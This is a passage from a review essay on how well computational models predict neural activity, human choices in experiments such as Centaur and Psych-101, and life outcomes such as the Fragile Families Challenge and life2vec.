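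The network had learned only from natural videos, but it also helped to predict responses to still images, moving dots and drifting striped patches, so it had not merely memorised responses to videos. With the shared network, 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching videos were enough to score above 0.55 on the striped patches, which again took more than an hour without it.

Neuroscientists call a model fitted to one animal in this way a digital twin, because they can use it to run experiments they don't have time to run on the animal. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to patterns at a particular angle. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the preferred angle that Wang and colleagues measured in the twin typically differed by only 4 degrees from the one in the living mouse.

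Studies of people mostly use fMRI, a brain scan that tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag a few seconds behind the activity of neurons. *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025) describes a contest in which teams had to predict scans of four people watching films. The training data was mostly from the sitcom *Friends*, but the final test used six films chosen to differ from it. An early version of Meta's model TRIBE v2 beat the other 262 teams.

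d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, trained TRIBE v2 on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people. It takes its features from existing AI models for video, sound and text. They then tested it on 695 other people without retraining it. Its predictions were closer to a group's average response than most participants' own scans were. On the best recordings, its correlation with the average was nearly 0.4, about twice the typical participant's.

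This comparison favors the model, because averaging removes both the noise in each scan and the differences between people. A model can therefore predict an audience's average response quite well but any one member's response very poorly. Suppose that at one spot in the brain, the group average has a correlation of 0.4 with the model's predictions and 0.2 with one woman's scan. If the rest of her activity is unrelated to the predictions, the model's correlation with her scan is only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

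Some differences between people are predictable, though. *RABBiT* (Moussa and Toneva, 2026) describes a model of brain responses to speech that can adapt to a new listener. Five minutes of the listener's brain scans were enough to improve its predictions. After ten minutes, the gains were largest in the higher-level language areas, where people differ most. If those differences were only noise, the extra scans would not have improved the predictions.

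RABBiT is also more accurate than TRIBE v2 on speech. Moussa and Toneva trained it on six people watching *Friends* and tested it on 324 others listening to stories. It predicted activity better than TRIBE v2 in the areas that process sound and in nearby language areas, although it is about 80 times smaller. The two were about equal in the frontal language areas. TRIBE v2 is more general because it also handles film, and this test gave it no images to use.

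### Whether more data and larger models help

The evidence that more data helps is fairly strong. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to having more data. TRIBE v2's accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the hours of scans per person doubled. d'Ascoli and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau and infer that nobody has yet reached the ceiling. The gains per doubling must shrink before accuracy gets there, but their data don't show at what point.

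The evidence that larger models help is less clear. Maier and colleagues note that scores across the field have risen substantially as networks and training sets have grown. But when Moussa and Toneva replaced RABBiT's speech network of 90 million parameters with one of 317 million, the difference was negligible. Adding scans from another experiment didn't consistently help either, though they tried few combinations and suspect that differences between the experiments interfered. More hours of similar recordings therefore seem more likely to improve accuracy than a bigger network or a mix of scans from different experiments.

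### Forecasting a whole brain

An encoding model is given what is on the screen. Forecasting a brain's next activity from its recent activity is a harder test, and more like weather forecasting. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) set up such a test in *ZAPBench* with a zebrafish larva, whose transparent body lets a microscope record nearly all of its brain. They recorded 71,721 neurons for two hours, scanning the whole brain about every 0.9 seconds, while the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. A model is given either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and has to predict the next half-minute.

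The researchers compared the models with two simple rules. One predicts that each neuron will continue at its recent average, and the other looks up the neuron's average response to the same point in the stimulus. The models mostly beat both rules. But when the models were given only four seconds of activity, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) still beat the lookup rule half a minute ahead. Models given four minutes of activity did better, especially towards the end of the half-minute. The test didn't go beyond half a minute, so it doesn't establish how far ahead a forecast could go.

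These forecasts don't conflict with the much shorter limit on predicting spikes in Nolte and colleagues' simulation, because the recordings are too slow to show single spikes. The fish also saw repeating stimuli. In one part of the experiment, light and dark alternated every 30 seconds, so a model could forecast some of the activity from the rhythm alone.

Lueckmann and colleagues found that models that predicted each neuron's activity only from its own past did about as well as models that could also use the other neurons. So the existing models may be missing much of the useful information in the neurons' interactions. A forecasting program written by an AI system later beat all the original models except at predicting a single step ahead (*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, 2025).

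Nobody knows how much more the models can improve. Lueckmann and colleagues expect even a perfect model to make some errors, because neurotransmitter release is partly random and the microscope doesn't record things like smells and changes in brain chemistry. They suggest that models should predict a range of possible futures instead of one. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) moves toward this by predicting the probability that each neuron will spike. On average, the predicted probabilities closely match how often the neurons spiked.

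### Rebuilding a brain from its wiring

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation from emulation much as Rapaport does. An emulation reproduces a system's inner workings, while a simulation reproduces only its outputs. Their example is a language model trained on a woman's diary. It may imitate her style convincingly, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. By this definition, the encoding models are simulations.

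An emulation needs a connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. To make a connectome, researchers cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers have completed connectomes for the brain of a female fruit fly and for the brain and nerve cord of a male.

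Researchers can turn a map of a brain's wiring into a working model by giving each neuron a simple rule, for example that it adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the whole fly brain have predicted how neurons respond and what circuits do during feeding and grooming. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behaviour that links sensation to movement in an untrained simulation of both the brain and the nerve cord.

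There has also been progress with the roundworm, which had defeated modellers according to the Astral Codex Ten essay. Models that connect the worm's wiring to a simulated body now reproduce some of its basic behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far the work has got in five species:

| Animal | Wiring mapped in detail | Neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
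| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About 50% | Reproduce basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain of a female, brain and nerve cord of a male | Tens of thousands | Predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain photographed, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce particular circuits and responses to moving patterns |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% | Simulate pieces of cortex with partly guessed wiring |
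| Human | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Test whether computers can handle the scale |

No model of any of these species scores well on all the criteria that Zanichelli and colleagues use, such as accurate wiring, varied cell types and the ability to learn. Researchers also very rarely have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal. The zebrafish in ZAPBench will be the first vertebrate with both for its whole brain, once researchers finish tracing its wiring.

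### What a mammal still lacks

A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would still leave out much of what an emulation needs. Electron microscope images show where synapses are but reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly each one acts. Modellers therefore have to guess these strengths or adjust them until the model's activity looks right. Newer methods that swell the tissue and label its molecules may eventually supply some of this information.

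Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. Brains use hundreds of these signals, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them. A connectome records a brain at the moment of death, so a model also needs rules for plasticity, the way synapses strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear with experience. If those rules are wrong, the copy might behave well briefly but fail to learn.

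Finally, researchers need recordings to check the model against. They can record only about 1% of a mouse's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recordings of mammals for the foreseeable future. Recording more of the brain's ordinary activity may not be enough, because many different settings of a model can fit the same recordings. To choose between them, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off and see whether the model responds as the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest first learning how structure determines function in small animals, then applying that knowledge to mammals.

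Computing speed is a smaller problem. By one estimate, a modern chip is already fast enough to simulate a mouse brain made of simple neurons, but it has less than a third of the memory required. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a brain simulator on the scale of 100 trillion synapses, roughly the number in a human brain. But even a simulation of that size can't emulate a particular person's brain, because nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain.

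*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) lists a coarse model of the whole mouse brain as feasible within five years and a working digital twin of the human brain as a twenty-year goal. The mouse model is plausible in that time if enough of its detail can be filled in by guesswork. The human twin depends on solving all the problems above in a brain with about a thousand times more neurons than a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world now work directly on brain emulation.

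### Whether a predicted response is a model of thought

A sceptic can accept all the encoding results and still object that fitting a brain's responses is not the same as modelling thought. Someone watching a film may also be worrying about whether she left the oven on. That worry affects her scan, but averaging across a hundred viewers mostly removes it, and a model given only the film can't predict it. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't model how it produces behaviour. The mice in Wang and colleagues' study were also only watching.

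These models have learned more than a list of responses, though the sceptic is right about thought. Wang and colleagues gave their network no anatomical data, but they used the weights it learned for each neuron to predict which of 11 cell types the neuron belonged to. They were right 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Some of that accuracy came from differences in the neurons' depth, but the weights still helped after the researchers accounted for depth. A model of responses can therefore capture something about how a brain is organised, even if it doesn't work as the brain does.

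Encoding models refute the broad claim that brains are too complex or too noisy to model at all, but not Landgrebe and Smith's narrower claim about models that an engineer could use to build or emulate a complex system. The fly models are a better test of that claim. A fly has the seven properties of a complex system as much as any other organism, and a model built from its wiring already predicts what some of its circuits do. Landgrebe and Smith would have to argue that predicting a feeding circuit isn't enough to make a model adequate. They could fairly add that no model yet does everything a fly does, let alone predicts what one particular fly will do.

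## How well models predict choices in experiments

In most of those brain studies, the people and animals only watched or listened. Psychologists also have large datasets of people making decisions, usually from simple experiments where someone repeatedly chooses between a few options.

### Choosing between gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between two gambles, such as a certain $5 and a 40% chance of $15. They used 9,831 different pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier study. They fitted models to about 9,000 of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

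Most theories of such choices hold that people give each gamble a value and tend to pick the one they value more. In expected utility theory, the value of gamble A is

$$V(A) = \sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$$

where each x is a possible payout, p is its probability and u(x) is how much the payout matters to the person. Prospect theory also replaces p with a subjective weight, because people may treat a 5% chance as if it were larger. In both cases, Peterson and colleagues turned values into choices with the formula

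$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta V(A)}}{e^{\eta V(A)} + e^{\eta V(B)}}$$

where η measures how consistently people pick the gamble they value more. If A is worth one unit more than B and η is 1.39, people pick A 80% of the time. These models therefore predict a distribution of choices and leave the single choice to chance.

The researchers used neural networks to find the best-fitting utilities and weights, instead of choosing a formula for them. They also trained a network with no psychological assumptions, which took in both gambles and returned P(A). They treated its accuracy as an estimate of the noise ceiling. The table shows how often each model predicted the choice that most people made, and the model's completeness, with tossing a coin as the baseline.

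| Model | Majority choice predicted | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned by a network | 81.4% | 90% |
| Prospect theory, learned by a network | 82.3% | 93% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% | 98% |
| Network without assumptions | 84.8% | 100% by definition |

The network without assumptions did best partly because the value people give one gamble depends on what the other one offers. The mixture of theories captures most of this effect. It uses two versions of the utilities and two of the weights, and blends them differently for each pair of gambles. It is almost as accurate as that network, and psychologists can see what it assumes.

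The true ceiling may be higher than 84.8%, but no model could reach 100%. If 55% of people prefer one gamble, most of a random group of 15 will still prefer the other about 35% of the time. Predicting the majority's choice is also easier than predicting any one person's, because that person may not choose as most people do.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wanted a single model for every experiment they could describe in words, including tasks that a theory of gambling doesn't cover, such as memorising words or sorting objects into categories. They wrote out the sessions of 60,092 people as text, including the instructions, what each person saw and chose, and what happened next. The collection, called Psych-101, contains the 160 experiments and 10.7 million choices that Oh and Gobet later used.

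The researchers then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on this text, a process called fine-tuning, and named the result Centaur. They left Llama's 70 billion parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of that number. The training adjusted the added parameters only to reduce errors in predicting human choices, and it took about five days on a single chip.

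The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Before each choice, Centaur received the text of the session so far and assigned a probability to each option. Its average prediction error (negative log-likelihood) was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for Llama without this training and 0.56 for older cognitive models, each designed for one kind of experiment. Centaur predicted choices better than the older models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

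An average surprise of 0.44 nats means that Centaur typically gave the option a person chose a probability of

$$e^{-0.44} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%, compared with 57% for the older models. This looks like a small gain, but it adds up over a session. Centaur would typically give a person's whole sequence of 100 choices more than 100,000 times the probability that an older model would.

The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Binz and colleagues gave each older model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur can adjust its predictions for each person based on their earlier choices.

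Centaur's accuracy depends heavily on those earlier choices. In two experiments, including one on Peterson and colleagues' gambles, it scored well above the estimated noise ceiling. The estimate treated each choice as separate, while Centaur could use patterns across choices. When Binz and colleagues had it predict each choice without the earlier ones, it did only about as well as the older models and reached roughly half the ceiling.

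### Changing the task

Predicting new participants in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test, so Binz and colleagues also tested predictions for experiments that they had left out of Psych-101. One kept the structure of a Psych-101 game in which players look for treasure, but replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another added a third option to a two-option game. A third test used logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), although Psych-101 contained no experiments on logical reasoning. The table converts the scores into typical probabilities for the option a person chose.

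| Test | Centaur | Llama | Older cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur did well with the new story and the third option. The older model's 38% in the three-option game was barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers had fitted it to the two-option version. Centaur's result on logic was much weaker. LSAT questions usually have five possible answers, so random guessing would give each one a 20% chance. Centaur improved on Llama, but it may not have predicted people's answers better than chance.

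In another test, Centaur took the role of a participant predicting how an opponent would play four economic games. Some opponents were human, and others were artificial, with choices that had matching statistics. Centaur predicted the human opponents correctly 64% of the time and the artificial ones 35% of the time. People in the original study also found the human opponents easier to predict. This is evidence that Centaur has learned how people in particular tend to behave, as well as how to find patterns in general. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives 64% as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments, but the figure comes from this one test and is close to the typical probability of 64% only by coincidence.

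People took longer over choices where Centaur spread its probability more evenly among the options. Centaur also accounted for response times better than Llama or the older models did.

### Whether Centaur uses the task

Several groups of psychologists suspect that Centaur predicts choices while making little use of the task instructions. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed the task description and left only the record of past choices. In some experiments, Centaur still predicted choices better than the older models. When they removed the past choices instead, it did worse than the older models in other experiments. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns that link one choice to the next, such as repeating the last answer.

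At Zhejiang University, Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. In one of these, participants learned which trees grow well in which garden. Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever the rest of the text said.
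- They removed everything except the letters the participant had pressed.

Centaur still beat the older models on all four tasks after the first two changes, and on two of them when it had only the letters. It didn't switch to answering "J". Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data.

The test with the false order is weaker evidence than it looks. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what a participant will do, and the text still showed a participant pressing other keys, so a reader would reasonably conclude that she was ignoring the order. The round-by-round text also reveals much of the task, such as how many points she would have won by planting the tree. The test with only the letters is stronger evidence that Centaur uses habits in people's choices. But every change made its predictions significantly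 worse, so it was also using the rest of the text.

Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about these findings but had received no reply by publication. Ding told the site that the work wasn't meant to deny Centaur's value. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said that four tasks were too few to refute the larger project, but he thought the burden of proof had shifted to its supporters.

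The most thorough answer so far comes from Oh and Gobet, who removed information in stages from 27 experiments and tested eight of their own models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{surprise with the changed text}}{\ln k - \text{surprise with the full text}}$$

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the surprise from guessing at random. With two options, ln k is 0.69 nats, so if removing the instructions raised a model's surprise from 0.44 to 0.48 nats, R would be 0.84.

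The average result was the same when the researchers removed the instructions, which is consistent with Liu and Ding's conclusion that instructions matter little. The researchers then kept the layout of each round but replaced its contents with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points". R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the past choices, R was −0.26. Xie and Zhu's finding held in the two of their tasks that Oh and Gobet tested, but not on average across all the tasks.

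A model that loses information should do no worse than guessing, so some of the drop in performance probably came from the strangeness of the altered text. The result still rules out the idea that past choices alone generally explain the predictions. A second test, which shuffled the earlier rounds, also supports this conclusion. Shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects and the order of the rounds didn't matter. It did change the predictions in an experiment where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

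### Predicting choices and producing them

A model can predict each choice well and still behave unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose a woman chooses the left-hand slot machine for 50 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses the right-hand one for the next 50. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But if the same model played the game, starting on the left-hand machine, it would never switch.

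Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a game like this. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting a simple learning program's next choice from the record of its earlier choices. When Centaur played the game itself, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama, and in some runs it never changed machines.

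They also ran the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it didn't explore more with six choices left. Binz and colleagues had cited the same task as evidence for Centaur because it scored an average of 54.1 points to people's 52.8 and explored unfamiliar options about as much. The two groups measured different things, and a player can earn a human-like score without changing its strategy when people would. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in Psych-101, Centaur did worse than a specialised model both at predicting people and at playing. It was much more likely than people to keep using an old rule after the rule had changed, and to abandon a correct one.

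These failures show that Centaur doesn't have the distribution of human choices exactly right. The probability of a whole session is the product of the probabilities of its choices, each given the ones before:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(c_t \mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})$$

If Centaur gave the right probabilities after every possible history, the sessions it produced would vary as much as people's do. They don't, so it must be wrong after some histories. These may be histories that people rarely produce, such as staying with a losing machine for 40 rounds, so errors there would hardly affect its average score on human data. But when Centaur plays alone, repeating choices slightly too often can lead it into those histories.

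Centaur passes at least one test of this kind. In the treasure game, some people repeat whatever has paid off, others plan ahead using what they know about the game, and others mix the two. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's sessions included all three strategies, as the human sessions did. A model that had learned only how the average player behaves would not have produced this variety.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur also lacks basic limits of human thought, so simple changes to an experiment can make it behave in highly implausible ways. In a test of short-term memory, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics also found superhuman reaction times.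 Lacking these limits is a serious fault in a stand-in for human participants, though remembering more digits than people do doesn't make a machine less capable.

### Model size and new experiments

Oh and Gobet's August 2026 study suggests that the remaining errors have different causes in familiar and new experiments. On familiar ones, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their own copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur when fine-tuning could change more of the smaller model. Adding participants also helped less and less. For their largest model, four successive doublings of the training data lowered the surprise by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats.

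Among fine-tuned models from one family, a tenfold increase in size raised the probability they typically gave to people's choices by about 1% in relative terms on familiar experiments and about 11% on new kinds of experiment. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. Much of what the models learned from Psych-101 therefore seems specific to certain kinds of experiment, while a larger model's general knowledge helps with others.

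Although they didn't test it, Oh and Gobet think a wider range of experiments would probably help more than extra participants. Binz and other researchers have since assembled Psych-201, which is 3.5 times the size of Psych-101.

### Prediction and explanation

Bowers and colleagues' deepest objection is that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it, which would hold even if Centaur behaved exactly like a person. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and could probably learn any data with enough statistical regularity, including data unrelated to people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly denies that matching human behaviour shows that a model uses the same mechanisms. Oh and Gobet agree that their models are not theories of cognition, and offer them only as estimates of the noise ceiling.

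Binz and colleagues accept that Centaur has yet to be turned into a theory, and they give an example of how it could help. Participants in one experiment chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model that read the data suggested that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the theories in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and noticed that people sometimes sided with a reliable expert against the majority. A new rule that combined both strategies fitted as well as Centaur, and a person can understand it.

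In familiar experiments, models now predict the distribution of choices well, though they often get individual choices wrong. Critics dispute how far this success extends to new tasks and whether the predictions explain anything. Their case doesn't depend on human choices being too random to model. Xie and Zhu argue that choices contain so much pattern that a model can sometimes predict them without knowing the task.

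In both Psych-101 and Psych-201, each participant appears in only one experiment. Researchers therefore can't use either dataset to test whether knowing how someone gambles would help predict how that person learns or treats an opponent.

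## How well models predict particular people and their lives

In those experiments, people usually made their choices in one sitting, and researchers could describe the whole situation to a model. Anyone predicting a person's life may have to do so years ahead, before events that could affect the outcome have happened. The sceptic's case is strongest here, because the best predictions are often barely better than guessing the average.

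### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, sociologists invited other researchers to predict how the lives of a group of American teenagers and their families had turned out. The data came from a study of children born in large cities around 2000. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), its staff had interviewed more than 4,200 families six times. The contestants received 12,942 variables covering each child's first nine years, including family income and teachers' reports. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

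- the child's school grades;
- the child's perseverance, or "grit";
- whether the household had suffered material hardship;
- whether the family had faced eviction;
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job;
- whether the carer had taken job training.

The contestants trained their models on 2,121 families whose outcomes they knew, and the organisers tested the models on other families. They scored each model by

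$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where y is what happened to a family, ŷ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average for everyone scores 0.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that 160 teams tried to predict life outcomes and that none predicted any outcome very accurately. The best models did only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables that an expert had chosen. For grades, the best R² was 0.19. Because R² uses squared errors, the typical error was only 10% smaller than it would be from guessing the average (√0.81 = 0.9). If guessing the average typically missed a child's grades by 0.7 points on a four-point scale, the best model would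 miss by 0.63.

The size of the error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the team's method. This suggests that the teams were all missing the same information, though they also shared the same small training set.

### Where the errors came from

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected error into two parts:

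$$E\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat{f}(X)-E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

Here X is everything the study recorded about a child by age nine, Y is the outcome, and f̂(X) is the model's prediction. The first part, "irreducible error", is how much outcomes vary among children with identical records. The second, "learning error", is how far the prediction is from the average outcome of those children. Like a noise ceiling, irreducible error depends on what the researchers recorded, so it isn't necessarily due to chance.

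To find out what the records lacked, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. They chose many of them because the child's grades were much better or worse than the winning model had predicted. The interviews pointed to three causes of irreducible error.

Some events that affected children's schooling happened after the study had collected its last predictors. Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles attended school online and did well when he worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the term the study happened to measure, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model predicted an average grade of 3.15, but he got 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

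The study also missed things it could have recorded. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, and her grandparents' address got her into a better school. Her GPA was 3.75, while the model had predicted 3.04.

Other information was too coarse. In the survey, Hennessey said she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model predicted 2.71 for her, and she got 1.25.

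These stories are plausible, but the families told them with hindsight. Some children keep good grades after a parent dies, so knowing about Bella's father might have improved the prediction only a little. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have made the models much more accurate.

Learning error arises when a model has too few children to learn from. If all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even a model with an effect for each of 1,000 variables and each pair of them would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 children. Adding children reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Irreducible error falls when researchers add questions, but learning error may then rise because the model has more to learn from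 the same number of children.

### Outcomes that are easier to predict

The six outcomes might have been unusually difficult to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tried 484 outcomes from the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026). They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. The chosen model's median advantage over a regression on a single variable was 0.01.

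Some outcomes were much more predictable:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of chosen model | R² with one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Main carer is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Main carer has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Doctor has diagnosed the child with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Most of these things change slowly or have a long history by the time a child is 15. The complex models predicted height better than a simple model that used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's relative height at age nine, the simple model also reached 0.62.

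Outcomes that combined several answers were somewhat more predictable than the rest, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Combining answers averages out some of the accidents that affect a single answer, such as Charles's term in the basement.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and have so far analysed only half the families, so more specialised models might do better. But they scored about as well as the winners on the five contest outcomes they included.

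### Records of whole populations

Data on more people should reduce learning error, and government records cover millions. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used Danish registers of jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital diagnoses from 2008 to 2015. They wrote each person's records as a sequence of events, much like sentences in a text. They first trained a network called life2vec to fill in missing details in these sequences and recognise the right order of events. They then trained it to predict which people aged 55 or younger would die in the four years from January 2016.

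Savcisens and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions about individuals are possible. They report a Matthews correlation of 0.41, 11% better than the other methods they tried. This measure compares yes-or-no predictions with actual outcomes, with 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. The researchers adjusted it for people whose outcomes they didn't know.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, would give a very different impression. Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 die. A model predicts 100 deaths and is right about 42 of them, which gives a Matthews correlation of 0.41. Its accuracy is 98.8%, slightly worse than the 99% for predicting that everyone will survive. If a researcher tested the same model on equal numbers of people who died and people who survived, its accuracy would be about 71%. The accuracies of two models are therefore comparable only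 if both were tested on the same mix of outcomes.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* raises a similar problem with R² in the Fragile Families Challenge, where 6% of families in the training data had faced eviction but 21% had experienced a layoff.

Squaring life2vec's Matthews correlation gives 0.17, close to the contest's R² of 0.19 for grades. The 0.17 is the R² that yes-or-no predictions like life2vec's could reach after rescaling. This comparison is rough, because the model's probabilities might score higher and early death is a very different outcome from a school grade. Still, the two projects' results differ less than their conclusions suggest.

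The researchers also looked at five people who died although life2vec had rated them likely to survive. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack. Records of jobs and past hospital visits may contain no warning of such deaths.

A Dutch contest compared population records with a survey more directly. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, describe how 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to 2020. The registers covered nearly six million people aged 18 to 45. The survey had known outcomes for only 1,382, but it also asked about their health, relationships and plans for children. The organisers scored the models by

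$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did, and recall is the share of new parents whom the model identified. The best register model had 55% precision and 64% recall, for an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model had 91% precision and 66% recall, for an F1 of 0.76.

Part of that difference arose because births were more common in the survey sample. But when the organisers tested both models on the same people, the register model still made larger errors. Training it on more than about 100,000 people hardly helped. A version of life2vec adapted to the task scored 0.57, slightly below a standard method.

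Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people about their plans. A model given only their answers about whether and when they intended to have a child scored 0.64. A person's intentions may reflect many things that registers don't record.

### Agents that imitate individuals

Researchers can ask a language model to answer questions as a particular person would, rather than to predict what will happen to that person. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that Park and colleagues built in 2024. Each agent is a language model that imitates a real person using the transcript of an interview with them.

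One way to judge such an agent is to ask the person the same questions twice, perhaps two weeks apart. A normalised score divides the agent's agreement with her by her agreement with herself. If she repeats 80% of her answers and the agent matches 68% of them, the score is

$$\frac{0.68}{0.80} = 0.85$$

An agent with a normalised score of 85% is wrong about nearly a third of her answers. A model could also predict her answers more accurately than she repeats them herself. If all the questions have two options and she is equally consistent on each, the repeat-answer method gives a noise ceiling of 89%, and a perfect model would have a normalised score of 111%.

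An agent can also raise its score by predicting what people in general think. If 60% of people choose the most popular answer to each question, an agent that always gives that answer will typically score 75%. Only the remaining ten points of the 85% would come from information about her in particular.

Ye and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary language models have trouble inferring a person's distinctive values from her own statements, and that they often rely on stereotypes of her demographic group instead.

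To improve on this, the researchers trained a language model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. In tests published in November 2026, they gave each model some of a person's answers or writing and had it predict other answers or facts about that person. Chiron was correct 50.4% of the time on average across 29 kinds of questionnaire and text, compared with 39.3–41.8% for three leading language models. On four kinds of questionnaire that the researchers left out of its prediction training, Chiron was correct 39.1% of the time, compared with 37.0% for the best of the other models.

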